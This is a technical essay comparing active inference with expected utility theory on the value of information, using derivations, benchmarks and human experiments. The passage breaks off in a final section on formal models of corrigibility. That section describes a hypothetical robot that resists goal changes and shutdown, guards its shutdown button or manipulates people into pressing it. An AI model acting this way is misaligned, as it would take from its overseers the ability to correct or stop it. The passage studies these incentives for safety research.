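Friston and colleagues point out that expected free energy (G) reduces to expected utility when its information term is removed. An agent that maximizes expected utility can still have a reason to explore, because if it plans recursively, its expected utility already includes the value of information.

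Kuhn also considers a version in which the agent can leave an arm and correct its mistake. Gambling then yields a total reward of 2 if the first guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, while the cue guarantees a total of 1. An agent whose utility equals the total reward is indifferent. If its utility is the square root of the total, it prefers the cue, which has an expected utility of 1, compared with 0.707 for gambling. Kuhn argues that economists can produce this caution with an ordinary concave utility function, without a bonus for exploration. The information term doesn't produce it here, at least if log preferences are proportional to the reward at each step. Both plans then bring 0.693 nats of information and an expected reward of 1, so an agent using sophisticated inference is also indifferent.

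### A coin that makes no difference

To tell the theories apart, we need information that the agent will never use. A fair coin lies under a cup, and none of the agent's later choices or rewards depends on how it landed. The agent can lift the cup, but the log preference probability of seeing either face is 0.5 lower than that of seeing the closed cup.

For the expected utility agent, the value of information is zero and lifting the cup loses 0.5 in utility, so it leaves the cup alone. The active inference agent loses 0.5 in pragmatic value but gains 0.693 in epistemic value, so lifting the cup lowers its G by 0.193 and it looks. This holds for both standard and sophisticated inference, since the agent has no later choice to plan. If lifting the cup loses c units of utility and the inverse temperature is β, the agent looks whenever βc is less than 0.693. Very strong preferences therefore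 stop it from looking, but at any finite β it will still look if the loss of utility is small enough.

An expected utility agent can take into account that nobody knows in advance which facts will matter, so this uncertainty alone doesn't justify the active inference agent's extra exploration. Suppose a stranger might later offer 10 units for naming the face that is up. Knowing the answer would then be worth 5 units more than guessing, so the expected utility agent looks if it gives the offer a probability above 0.1. The theories disagree only if the agent's own model implies that the coin is unlikely to matter. If that model is wrong or leaves out some future uses of information, a built-in preference for information could still benefit the agent. That would be a reason to design an agent with such a preference, but the agent's own model would still imply that looking loses more than it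 gains.

### Why noise attracts neither agent

Neither agent has any reason to watch static on a television. Suppose the screen flickers at random between two images. The predicted observation has an entropy of 0.693 nats, and knowing the state doesn't reduce it, because no state determines which image comes next. The epistemic value is therefore 0.693 − 0.693 = 0. The value of information is also zero, because watching the screen doesn't change the agent's beliefs about anything else.

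The coin differs from the static because its face is a hidden state that existed before the agent looked. As with the lottery between A and B, the result depends on where chance enters the agent's model. If the modeller represents each flicker as a hidden state that the screen accurately displays, the active inference agent gains 0.693 nats every time it looks. The expected utility agent gains nothing, whether or not the flickers are modelled as hidden states.

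### Does free energy minimization require exploration?

Active inference researchers often present the information term as a consequence of the theory instead of an addition to it. They usually argue that an agent that minimizes free energy must expect to keep doing so, and will therefore choose actions it expects to lead to low free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, object that this argument leads to a quantity other than G, the expected free energy.

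They start from variational free energy and change only what the future requires. The agent hasn't yet made the observation, so they average over the observations it predicts. Its goals enter through a biased model, written C(o, s) here, which gives preferred outcomes high probability. They call the result the free energy of the future, FEF:

FEF(a) = E[ ln Q(s | o, a) − ln C(o, s) ]

G(a) = E[ ln Q(s | a) − ln C(o, s) ]

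The first contains the agent's belief after the observation, as variational free energy does, and the second contains its belief before the observation. Subtracting one from the other gives

G(a) = FEF(a) − epistemic value

The information term is therefore in G "by construction", as Millidge and colleagues put it. They also show that FEF can discourage exploration. In perception, variational free energy penalizes moving beliefs away from the prior, which keeps the agent from reading too much into its data. When this penalty is applied to expected future observations, it equals the expected information gain, so FEF treats information gain as a cost.

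Whether FEF penalizes information depends on how one splits the biased model. Millidge and colleagues get the penalty by combining biased probabilities for observations given states with unbiased predictions of the states. The pragmatic-and-epistemic form of G comes from a different split, C(o, s) = C(o) × Q(s | o, a), which makes FEF equal to minus the pragmatic value. FEF is then 0.916 for both the clear burrow and the draughty one, so the animal would be indifferent between them, like the expected utility maximizer. Both splits support Millidge and colleagues' main conclusion that minimizing FEF gives an agent no reason to seek information for its own sake.

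They propose a replacement, the free energy of the expected future, which is the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it wants to happen:

FEEF(a) = KL[ Q(o, s | a) ‖ C(o, s) ]

Once an observation arrives, the free energy of the expected future (FEEF) becomes ordinary variational free energy under the biased model. An agent could therefore use one quantity for both perception and planning, which it can't do with expected free energy (G). FEEF also contains the same epistemic value as G, and Millidge and colleagues expect it to produce identical epistemic behaviour.

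The burrows are a counterexample. FEEF equals G minus the ambiguity, which leaves only the risk, 0.223 in both burrows. FEEF rewards the animal for the information in the clear burrow, but it also rewards unpredictable sensations, and in the draughty burrow this second reward exactly offsets the clear burrow's advantage in information. FEEF also makes an agent prefer noise. If the agent likes two images equally, a screen that flickers between them has a FEEF of 0, while a screen that always shows the same one has a FEEF of 0.693. Both G and expected utility rank the two screens equally.

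### Four formulas for G

*The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) notes that researchers write expected free energy in various ways but concludes that "the imperative of the functional stays the same". Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, looked for a single definition from which all the common formulas would follow, and found that this works only under restrictions. They compare four:

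1. Risk over observations plus ambiguity.
2. Minus pragmatic value, minus epistemic value.
3. Risk over states plus ambiguity.
4. Expected energy minus entropy, which is −E[ ln C(o, s) ] − H[ Q(s | a) ].

The first and second are the forms of G used so far and are always equal. The third and fourth are equal to each other, and at least as large as the first two, if the agent's preferences over observations fit its preferences over states. This means that the preference probability of each observation must be the one that results from the preferred states:

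C(o) = Σₛ P(o | s) × C(s)

Many preferences over observations violate this condition. In an example by Champion and colleagues, there are two states and two observations, and each state produces its matching observation with probability 0.6. A modeller gives the observations preference probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The states would then need preference probabilities of 2 and −1, which is impossible. No distribution over states makes the first observation more probable than 0.6.

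The animal's preferences can fail in the same way. If its skin gave the correct reading nine times in ten everywhere, a preference probability of 0.8 for feeling warm would correspond to 0.875 for being warm. A stronger preference of 0.99 for feeling warm would correspond to 1.11 for being warm, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. All four formulas are equal if each observation reveals the state, but a theory of hidden states is least needed in that case.

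According to Champion and colleagues, the literature justifies risk over states plus ambiguity mathematically, by assuming that the agent will reach its preferred distribution of states. From that definition they can recover the fourth formula but not the first or second. Starting from risk over observations, they can obtain all four, but only intuition supports that starting point. The formula with an explicit reward for information is therefore among those without a derivation. They add that this doesn't make working active inference agents incoherent, since an agent can use either kind of preference with the matching formula.

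The modeller's choice of formula affects whether the agent looks at the coin. Suppose the cost of 0.5 applies to states, so that having the cup open has a log preference 0.5 lower than having it closed, whichever way up the coin is. Lifting the cup doesn't turn the coin over, so the probabilities of heads and tails are the same either way. Neither action leads to ambiguity, because an open cup always shows the face and a closed cup always looks the same. The third formula then differs between the two actions only by the cost, and the agent leaves the cup closed. If the closed cup flickered at random, leaving it closed would add 0.693 nats of ambiguity, which is more than the cost of 0.5, so the agent would lift it. The third formula therefore penalizes noisy observations rather than rewarding knowledge. The same 0.5 cost of looking leads to opposite choices depending on whether the modeller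 attaches it to observations or to states.

Defenders also derive expected free energy (G) from physics. Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) presents it as an upper bound on how surprising a system's future state will be. Millidge and colleagues compare G with a different quantity, the expected surprise of observations under the agent's preferences. They show that G is normally lower than this quantity by the information gain, so an agent can lower G without bringing its observations closer to what it prefers.

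Champion and colleagues report that a later derivation by Friston and his co-authors holds for systems in which random fluctuations are vanishingly small. The ambiguity term is redundant in such systems, but Friston and his co-authors keep it in applications so that agents will seek out unambiguous situations. Wei mentions a related condition, that an agent's future actions and observations have matching entropy, and says it is unknown whether real environments satisfy it. A derivation that assumes almost no noise can't by itself justify how an agent with noisy senses should weigh reward against clear observations.

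### Writing curiosity into the model

Another way to connect G with variational free energy is to change the agent's model. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025) multiply the generative model by a preference distribution over states and by three factors they call epistemic priors. The first favours plans that could lead to many different states, the second favours states that produce predictable observations, and the third favours combinations of states and observations from which the agent would learn about the model's parameters. De Vries and colleagues prove that the variational free energy of the enlarged model equals the average G of the agent's plans plus a complexity term, which measures how far the agent's beliefs depart from the original model. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) give a revised version of the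 result under the same title.

The proof works because variational free energy contains minus the log of the model, so multiplying the model by exp(x) subtracts x from the free energy, for any x. The three epistemic priors are the exponentials of the terms that G needs, and Nuijten and colleagues write that they constructed the priors to make the free energy decompose in this way. With the opposite signs in the exponents, the same method would produce an agent that avoids information. The theorem therefore lets a modeller express G-based planning as variational inference, which is useful for computation, but it gives no independent reason for an agent to have these priors.

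These priors are also unusual because they depend on the agent's final beliefs, whereas an ordinary prior is fixed before inference starts. The agent therefore has to find beliefs that minimize a free energy that changes with those beliefs. Nuijten and colleagues report that standard optimization converged to a solution in every environment they tried.

Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, replace the epistemic priors with explicit entropy terms and show that these terms are not enough for planning. Without a further correction, the agent can favour a plan by assuming good luck, as in Levine's example of the risky action. The correction adds the entropy of the agent's actions given its state, and only the entropy terms and the correction together give proper planning with G. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* similarly separates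 the incentive to seek information from the ability to let later actions depend on later states, and its simulations suggest that an agent needs both.

An expected utility agent can have an incentive to seek information it can use later, but only if it takes into account that what it will know depends on where it looks. Wei describes a common shortcut, QMDP, in which the agent plans as if it will see the true state from the next step on. In the T-maze, such an agent expects to know which arm holds the reward after one move, whether it visits the cue or waits, so it has no reason to visit the cue. An agent that plans as if it will never learn anything also gives the cue no value. So when agents without epistemic priors ignore the cue in a comparison, that is evidence about expected utility theory only if those agents plan over belief states.

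### Curiosity as a substitute for planning ahead

A reward for information could be useful even if it doesn't follow from first principles, because it can partly make up for planning without expecting to learn, as in the example of the traveller and the train. Wei studies two agents that plan this way, one that minimizes G and one that only maximizes reward. To find out how much the information reward helps, Wei measures how much reward each agent loses compared with one that plans optimally over its belief states. All three agents update their beliefs when observations arrive.

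Wei derives an upper limit on the loss for each of the two imperfect agents. Part of the limit is proportional to the information that the optimal agent would gain. Suppose rewards are at most 1 in size, and each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by 0.9. For every nat of that information, the limit grows by 90 times a constant for the agent that places no value on information, and by 80 times the same constant for the agent that minimizes G. If the multiplier is 0.99 instead, so that distant rewards matter more, the figures are 9,900 and 9,800. Epistemic value therefore lowers the limit, but by a smaller fraction the further ahead the agent has to plan.

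A lower maximum possible loss doesn't guarantee a lower actual loss, and the result needs strong assumptions. One is that each action provides at least 2 nats of information, as much as learning which of about seven equally likely possibilities is true. The cue in the T-maze provides only 0.693 nats, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Wei also assumes that the G-minimizing agent's choices are no further from optimal than those of the agent without the bonus, measured by how much each choice loses. The third assumption is that preferences are strong enough for the reward gained from an observation to outweigh the reduction in what is left to learn.

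That last assumption excludes cases in which the agent must choose between useful and useless information. For example, the T-maze could also contain two irrelevant coins under a single cup, and the agent could use its first move either to visit the cue or to look at both coins, with no penalty for either. The expected utility agent visits the cue and gets the reward. In sophisticated inference, visiting the cue is worth β for the reward plus 0.693 nats for the information. Looking at the coins and then gambling on an arm is worth 1.386 nats for the coins plus 0.693 for the arm, with an expected reward of 0. The agent therefore chooses the coins if β is below 1.386. The standard agent fixes both moves in advance, so it expects no reward from visiting the cue. It values that plan at 1.386 nats and the coin plan at 2.079, so it looks at the coins and gambles however strong its preferences are.

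## Experiments with simulated agents and with people

A reward for information can help an agent that plans without expecting to learn, but it can also distract an agent from its task. Simulations can test how often each happens. Experiments with people test whether human choices follow expected free energy (G), expected utility or neither.

### Learning from scratch

Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, tested an active inference agent on four control problems: swinging up a pendulum and holding it upright, driving a car up a hill (the mountain car problem), swinging the tip of a two-part arm (an acrobot) above a line, and swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart. The agent's model of the world is a neural network that starts untrained. The agent is given the reward function, but the reward is practically constant except near the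 goal, so it doesn't guide the agent until the agent has come across the goal.

At each step, the agent plans 40 steps ahead. It scores a plan by its log preferences, which equal the rewards, and by the information it expects to gain about the parameters of its model. Nuijten and de Vries compared it with a version that lacks the information terms and so maximizes only expected reward. They also ran PETS, which plans using several neural networks, both with and without an exploration bonus for actions whose results the networks predict differently. For each problem, they chose the best of four weights for this bonus.

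Each method had ten episodes to learn and ten runs with different random seeds. The table gives the average share of steps that each one spent in the goal region in its tenth episode:

| Problem | Active inference | Without information terms | PETS | PETS with bonus | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Mountain car | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
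| Acrobot | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Cart-pole | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

MBPO and SAC, which learn a policy instead of planning at every step, never averaged more than 0.30. The mountain car scores mean little, because in this version a car that rolls over the hilltop stays in the goal region unless it drives back. Nuijten and de Vries also changed their measure after the runs, having planned to count successful runs. By that count, the agent's lead over PETS with the bonus is significant on the mountain car but not on the acrobot.

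The most informative comparison is between the full agent and the same agent without information terms, because nothing else differs. When the goal is more than 40 steps away, all plans have the same expected reward, so the agent without these terms has no reason to move. It visited 0.2% of the acrobot's possible states, compared with 17% for the full agent. On the cart-pole, where random movements often swing the pole upright, the two agents did equally well. The agent without information terms also succeeded in every run on the pendulum and the cart-pole when the reward rose gradually towards the goal.

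This second agent maximizes expected reward over 40 steps, as if it would never learn anything more. None of the other baselines plans over belief states either. An expected utility maximizer that planned over belief states for all ten episodes would have a reason to search, but nobody could compute such a plan exactly for problems like these, so the information terms are a useful shortcut.

The shortcut still needs a sensible scale. The best bonus weight for PETS was 10 on the pendulum and 0 on the cart-pole, whereas the active inference agent used the same settings throughout. But Nuijten and de Vries point out that the scale of the agent's preferences acts as a bonus weight. They varied the weight of the information terms on three of the problems, with six runs each. Every run succeeded at weights from 0.1 to 1 times the original. At ten times, only four runs succeeded on the pendulum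 and two on the cart-pole, because the agent sometimes kept exploring instead of staying at the goal.

The original scale seems to have worked for the pendulum because reaching the goal was worth more than exploring. After the first episode, a typical unvisited state offered about 0.1 nats of information per step. Forty such steps are worth about 4 nats, while a single step at the goal is worth about 7 nats more than a step elsewhere, so the agent goes for the goal once it has it in view. The 4 nats also overstate what the agent would learn, because the planner counts the information in a region again for every step the agent spends there. The standard agent in the T-maze made a similar mistake.

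### Active inference without expected free energy

*Distributional Active Inference* (Akgül, Baykal and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 19 tasks, mostly with simulated robots. The method builds on distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the whole distribution of its future reward instead of only the average. It adds a compressed internal representation of states and actions, derived from active inference. The baselines included DRND, which has an exploration bonus, and DTD3, which is the same method without the active inference component.

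They ranked the methods in each run by final reward, with 1 as the best rank. On seven soft-robot tasks, with ten runs each, their method had an average rank of 1.6 and DTD3 had 2.0. On seven tasks with jointed robots, also with ten runs each, their method had 1.5 and DTD3 had 2.6. On five tasks in which the agent sees only camera images, with five runs each, their method had 2.0 and DTD3 had 3.8. Their method had a better average rank than DTD3 in all three groups, but ranks don't show how large the differences in reward were.

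However, Akgül and colleagues acknowledge that their agent has no explicit expected free energy objective and no separate epistemic value. It learns a policy with a high expected reward and explores by adding noise to its actions. Its success is evidence for this way of representing uncertainty, but its objective is closer to that of an expected utility maximizer.

The same is true of an earlier success. In *Scaling active inference*, Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues (2019) compared their agent with DDPG, which learns without a model of the world, on a pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot. Over five runs, their agent learned from about a tenth as much experience as DDPG. But the rewards in these tasks already guided the agent well, so they switched off its epistemic value and it only maximized expected reward. They tested exploration separately on the mountain car, where the full agent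 covered more of the possible states than agents that sought only reward, with or without random noise in their actions, but none of these baselines had an information bonus.

### The frozen lake

*Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) used a task in which an agent had to find a frisbee on a frozen lake, a grid of nine squares. The frisbee was on one of two squares and a hole was on the other. An episode scored 100 if the agent reached the frisbee and 0 if it fell into the hole. The baselines were two versions of Q-learning, which learns the value of each action from experience, and a Bayesian agent that had beliefs about rewards and movements and explored using random draws from those beliefs. None of these baselines had a separate bonus for gaining information. Each agent completed 200 runs of 500 episodes.

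When the frisbee stayed in one place, active inference averaged 99.88 and the Bayesian agent 99.76. When the researchers swapped the frisbee and the hole five times during a run, active inference still averaged 98.90, while the Bayesian agent fell to 64.39 and the better version of Q-learning to 66.08.

The difference comes from the agents' prior knowledge. The active inference agent's model included both possible arrangements, so after one fall it could infer that the arrangement had changed. The baselines had to unlearn the old location gradually. An agent with this model should lose one episode after each swap and, on average, half an episode at the start. That leaves 494.5 successes out of 500, or 98.9 points, which matches the active inference agent's score. An expected utility maximizer with the same model would lose the same episodes. Sajid and colleagues say that more sophisticated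 reinforcement learning methods might have suited the task better.

### What a better score means

All these benchmarks measure reward or success. If an agent maximizes expected reward, has a correct model and plans perfectly over its belief states, no other agent with the same information can get more reward on average. So when an active inference agent scores higher, the baseline must have had a worse model or planned less well. That can be a good reason to build agents that minimize G, but it can't show that expected utility theory recommends the baseline's behaviour.

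The theories differ over whether an agent would give up reward for information it won't use, as with the coin under the cup. In a benchmark, this sacrifice would show up as a lower score, like the scores Nuijten and de Vries's agent got when its information terms had ten times their usual weight. In experiments with people, we can look for the sacrifice directly.

### A lottery of snacks

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, tested the prediction that an agent can prefer a lottery to any of its prizes. Twenty students in Salzburg came to the experiment hungry and rated 18 snacks. The researchers kept the six from the middle of each student's ranking. Each student then made 300 choices between two lotteries, each offering one to four different snacks with equal probability. At the end, the researchers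 picked one choice at random and gave the student a snack from the chosen lottery.

The active inference model tested in the experiment minimizes risk, so it prefers lotteries with higher entropy, other things being equal. A lottery with one certain snack has an entropy of 0, and one with four equally likely snacks has an entropy of 1.386 nats. Expected utility theory gives this entropy no weight.

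In a regression that controlled for expected utility and attitudes to risk, 14 students showed a significant preference for entropy and three showed a significant aversion to it. When active inference gave a lottery at least a 70% probability of being chosen and expected utility theory gave it at most 55%, the students chose that lottery 75% of the time.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues then fitted both theories to each student's choices, estimating how much the student liked each snack and how consistently they chose. They compared the models by a score called the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes extra parameters. In their version, a score closer to zero is better:

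| | Active inference | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency estimated for each student | −4,680 | −4,957 |
| Same consistency for all students | −5,171 | −5,167 |

When how consistently each student chooses is estimated separately, active inference fits 15 of the 20 students better. One student accounts for 182 points of its 276-point lead, but the researchers' main comparison, which is less sensitive to outliers, also favoured active inference. The lead disappears when all students are assumed to be equally consistent, so the evidence for entropy seeking depends partly on how the model treats noise in people's choices.

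Someone who likes two snacks equally but prefers a coin toss between them violates the independence axiom, just as the active inference agent did with outcomes A and B. The snack experiment is only indirect evidence of such a violation, because the snacks in a lottery were similar in value but not equal. A more direct test would be to find two snacks that a person likes equally, then see whether the person would pay a few cents to let a coin decide. An expected utility maximizer with utilities only over snacks and money would refuse.

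The experiment also can't separate the effect of entropy from that of the number of snacks, since all the snacks in a lottery were equally likely. People may just like seeing more food on the screen. To find out, one could offer two lotteries over the same two snacks, one with probabilities of 50% and 50%, the other with 90% and 10%. The number of snacks is the same, but the entropies are 0.693 and 0.325 nats.

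In a second experiment, 19 students chose between sets of colours and then saw one colour drawn at random from their set. They tended to choose the larger sets. Food and money cannot explain this preference, but a liking for fuller displays could. Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe the preference for entropy as keeping one's options open. This is a little misleading, because a student who picks the larger set has no further choice to make.

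They also grant that a utility model could accommodate the preference for entropy. *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* goes further and describes surprise minimization as an extension of utility maximization.

### Pain in return for useless information

People will also accept pain to learn facts they can't use. In *When knowledge hurts*, Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023) showed 40 people a series of 96 coin flips. Each flip won them one of two amounts of points, which they expected to exchange for money. Before the flip, they could accept a painful burst of heat on the forearm to learn how many points each side of the coin was worth. If they refused, they saw how the coin landed but not what they had won. The winnings went into their total either way.

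People accepted the heat less often as it became more painful, but they still accepted the highest of three levels in nearly half of the trials. An expected utility maximizer who cares only about money and pain would always refuse the heat. Active inference, by contrast, predicts that people will accept some pain, because knowing which side carries which amount is worth 0.693 nats.

But this information is 0.693 nats whatever the two amounts are, and yet each increase of about 11 points in the gap between them multiplied the odds of accepting the pain by 2.6. The odds also rose with the average of the two amounts. People's enjoyment of seeing large winnings could explain the effect of the average. The effect of the gap is harder for active inference to explain, since a wider gap adds no information and leaves the average the same.

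An expected utility theorist can explain both effects by assigning utility to feelings about the outcome, such as hope or the discomfort of not knowing. Bode and colleagues found some support for this in an exploratory analysis, where more anxious people chose the information more often when the pain was low. The theorist must then drop the assumption that only money and pain matter, but can still average utilities weighted by their probabilities.

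Other experiments have used money as the price of information. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, 40 people could pay to learn the outcome of a lottery early. They did so in 44% of trials, less often as the price rose, and gave up 2.87% of their available winnings on average. *The effect of noninstrumental information on reward learning* extends this finding to people who had to learn the rewards by experience. They chose a worse option more often if choosing it immediately revealed a delayed outcome.

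Whether people want news also depends on the probability of the outcome. In one experiment in *Uncertainty and Denial*, people said whether they would want early news of a gain or loss of $1,000, at prices from nothing to $2,000. When the news had a price, people wanted it most at intermediate probabilities, though the effect was small. This agrees with epistemic value, which is 0.693 nats for an outcome with a probability of 50% and 0.056 nats at 99%. When the news was free, however, people wanted it steadily more as the outcome became more likely. The paper suggests that people who refuse free news prefer to "live in denial". A utility for beliefs can account for this preference because, unlike epistemic value, it can be negative.

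### Fitting models to human exploration

In *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) fitted active inference to the choices of 25 people collecting apples in an imaginary forest. In each of 120 trials, participants chose between a safe path that yielded six apples and a risky path that yielded between zero and twelve. The risky path was good in some trials and bad in others. In some trials, participants could give a ranger one apple to find out which.

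Active inference had a better BIC than two reinforcement learning models, one with and one without a model of the task. Zhang and colleagues cite the participants' strong tendency to ask the ranger as evidence that active inference captures exploration. But asking also increases the average number of apples a participant gets. The risky path yields 9.6 apples on average when it is good and 2.4 when it is bad. Without the ranger's advice, both paths average 6 apples. With the advice, a participant can take the risky path when it is good and the other path when it is bad, for an average of (9.6 + 6)/2 = 7.8 apples, or 6.8 after subtracting the one apple given up for the advice. An expected utility maximizer who knew these averages would always ask.

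The comparison was also uneven. The active inference model had separate adjustable weights for reward and for each of two kinds of information, while neither rival model had an information bonus. These weights make it effectively an expected utility model with two information bonuses. Its success shows that information helps explain people's choices, but not that people weight information in the way G specifies.

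The participants also wore electrodes that measured brain activity. Zhang and colleagues traced signals related to expected free energy to the frontal pole and the middle frontal gyrus, two regions at the front of the brain. Bode and colleagues cite related work in monkeys, where dopamine neurons signal both expected reward and expected information. These findings fit a brain that puts reward and information on a common scale. An active inference agent and an expected utility maximizer with an information bonus would both use such a scale, so the location of the signals doesn't favour either theory.

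Models from outside both theories can also do well. *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* compares ordinary reinforcement learning with a model based on how animals look for food, in which people judge their current option against a threshold instead of comparing it with the alternative. Across 94 people and 28,200 choices, the foraging model had an Akaike information criterion of 14,116.5, against 14,746 for reinforcement learning. Lower scores are better, and the criterion penalizes extra parameters. A model that beats ordinary reinforcement learning may still be far from the best account of how people explore.

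How well an information bonus predicts choices also depends on its exact form. *Interpretable abstractions of artificial neural networks predict behavior and neural activity* used neural networks to find formulas for how people value information in one task. In another task, with 89 people, these formulas predicted choices better than a standard bonus based on how often a person has tried each option. So even if active inference outperforms one bonus model, a model with a different bonus might do better still.

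### Why the same choices fit both theories

The overlap is exact in the simplest case. Consider two options that differ by ΔU in expected utility and by ΔI in epistemic value. With no habits, an active inference agent chooses the first with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(β × ΔU + ΔI)))

where γ is the precision and β is the inverse temperature. An expected utility maximizer with an information bonus and noisy choices has

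P = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ(ΔU + λ × ΔI)))

where θ measures how consistently the person chooses and λ is the utility of a nat of information. The formulas give the same probability for every pair of options if θ = γβ and λ = 1/β. For example, let γ = 2 and β = 0.5, so that θ = 1 and λ = 2. If the first option has one unit less expected utility and 0.693 nats more information, both formulas give it a probability of 0.595. Both models have two adjustable numbers, so a penalty for extra parameters doesn't help to choose between them.

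Even without an information bonus, a curved utility function can fit some of the same choices. Suppose the earlier choice is now between a sure $10 and an even chance of $12 or nothing. With β = 0.1 per dollar, an active inference agent takes the lottery. An expected utility maximizer also takes it if utility rises with the fourth power of the money, because half of 12⁴ is slightly more than 10⁴.

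If we multiply all the amounts by ten, which has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, the active inference agent takes the sure $100, while the person with the fourth-power utility still gambles. But a utility function that curves upwards for small sums and downwards for large ones could also explain both of the agent's choices, so an experimenter needs many different gambles to rule out curvature.

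Choice noise can also look like curiosity, because a person who picks the worse option by mistake can still learn something from it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, participants occasionally took the risky path even late in the session, when they knew it was bad. The active inference model didn't capture this, and the researchers suggest that the participants had forgotten the rewards. An information bonus can raise the share of choices for a worse option above half, but the kind of noise in these formulas can only bring it close to half.

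### Changing the stakes but not the information

A better experiment would vary how much money is at stake and hold the information fixed. In each round, the experimenter lays face down a card that is equally likely to be red or black. The participant can buy a look at the card before guessing its colour, and wins a stake if the guess is right. In a second condition, a computer announces a random guess for the participant before offering the look, so looking can't affect the winnings.

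Participants should see the result of a round only if they buy the look, and they should receive all their winnings in one sum after a hundred or more rounds. Otherwise they would learn the colour after the guess whether or not they bought the look, so the information couldn't affect their choice, as happened with sophisticated inference in the T-maze. The experimenter varies the price to find the one at which a participant buys the look half the time, which ordinary choice noise doesn't shift.

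The table gives the predicted prices for three kinds of participant, all with utility proportional to money. The active inference agent has β = 1 per dollar. The last participant also gets utility equal to 5% of the stake from knowing the result early.

| | Useful look, $2 stake | Useful look, $20 stake | Useless look, $2 stake | Useless look, $20 stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, money only | $1.00 | $10.00 | $0 | $0 |
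| Active inference | $1.69 | $10.69 | $0.69 | $0.69 |
| Expected utility, money and early knowledge | $1.10 | $11.00 | $0.10 | $1.00 |

The useless look best distinguishes the three participants. The first would pay nothing for it at any stake, the second would always pay 69 cents, and the third would pay more as the stake rises. A curved utility for money can't make a useless look worth buying. The experimenter should mix small and large stakes in the same session, in case people adjust their sense of what counts as a large sum.

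Bode and colleagues' experiment was close to the useless condition, except that participants accepted pain in exchange for the information. They accepted more pain when more was at stake, a result that resembles the third row more than the second. But participants could earn at most ten Australian dollars in total from their points, so the test is worth repeating with larger sums and with prices in money.

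If the price of a useless look did stay constant, an expected utility theorist could explain it by adding a fixed bonus to utility for each nat of information. Active inference would then need a further test, because it allows only one exchange rate between information and money. At $1 per nat, the same person should pay $1.39 to look at a card with four equally likely suits, which gives 1.386 nats. They should also pay 69 cents to exchange a snack for an even lottery between that snack and another they like equally. An expected utility theory with separate bonuses for curiosity and variety would allow any combination of these prices.

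## Formal models of changing goals and of shutdown

In the models and experiments discussed so far, the agent's goals stay the same. But some actions change an agent's later goals or determine whether it keeps running. AI safety researchers study such choices because they affect whether people could correct a capable AI system. Most of their formal models use expected utility, so we should check how much of this work carries over to active inference.

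### Why a maximizer protects its goals

A robot gets one unit of utility for each crate of apples it picks, and it expects to pick ten. Its engineers plan to make it value pears instead, after which it would pick ten crates of pears and one of apples. Its present utility function assigns 10 to keeping its goal and 1 to the change, so it will prevent the change if doing so loses it fewer than nine crates of apples. The changed robot would be just as satisfied with its pears, but the present utility function counts only apples. Ulysses reasoned similarly when he had the crew tie him to the mast before the sirens could change what he wanted.

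The robot would give up almost ten crates of apples to avoid shutdown, because shutdown would mean no apples, and it would do so even without a fear of death. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes resistance to shutdown and modification as expected by default.

Expected utility theory doesn't strictly imply resistance, because it allows any utility function, including one that rewards the agent for accepting changes. But it is difficult to write such a function without creating another bad incentive.

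### The shutdown button

Soares and colleagues (2015) called an agent corrigible if it lets its overseers correct it, and tried to specify this for an agent with a shutdown button. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists their requirements: the agent should shut down when the overseers press the button, neither prevent nor cause a press, make sure any agents it creates are corrigible, and otherwise pursue some ordinary goal.

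*Absolutist AI* (2023) describes the usual approach, which is to make shutting down the best action if the button is pressed and working the best action otherwise, while leaving the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed. Suppose the apple robot expects to harvest ten crates and gets a bonus for shutting down after a press. If the bonus is 8, the robot guards the button. If it is 12, the robot tries to get someone to press it. Only a bonus of exactly 10 removes both incentives, and the bonus has to change whenever the expected harvest does. Even with the right bonus, the robot won't repair a frayed button wire if doing so would reduce its harvest by a tenth of a crate.

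Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose making shutdown an agent's only final goal. Soares and colleagues had worried that such an agent would manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this problem, and that an agent that shuts itself down would also serve as a tripwire for dangerous capabilities.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function satisfies all of Soares and colleagues' criteria across a class of partially observable decision problems that include shutdown and rewiring actions. The paper instead uses several reward functions in strict order of priority, with safety ahead of the task. An agent that ranks outcomes this way won't accept even a tiny loss of safety for any amount of task reward. This ranking violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity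 axiom, so the agent does not maximize a single expected utility.

An active inference modeller can get a cruder version of this priority by giving a forbidden outcome a preference probability of zero. But if every available action carries some risk of that outcome, the agent can't identify the safest one.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) took a different approach in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelling a robot whose objective is to satisfy a particular human's preferences but which is uncertain what they are. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the principles behind such models: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain about them, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

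The robot has a plan whose utility to the human, U, it doesn't know. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the plan and let the human decide. A human who knows U and chooses well allows the plan if U is positive and otherwise switches the robot off. The robot's gain from deferring is therefore
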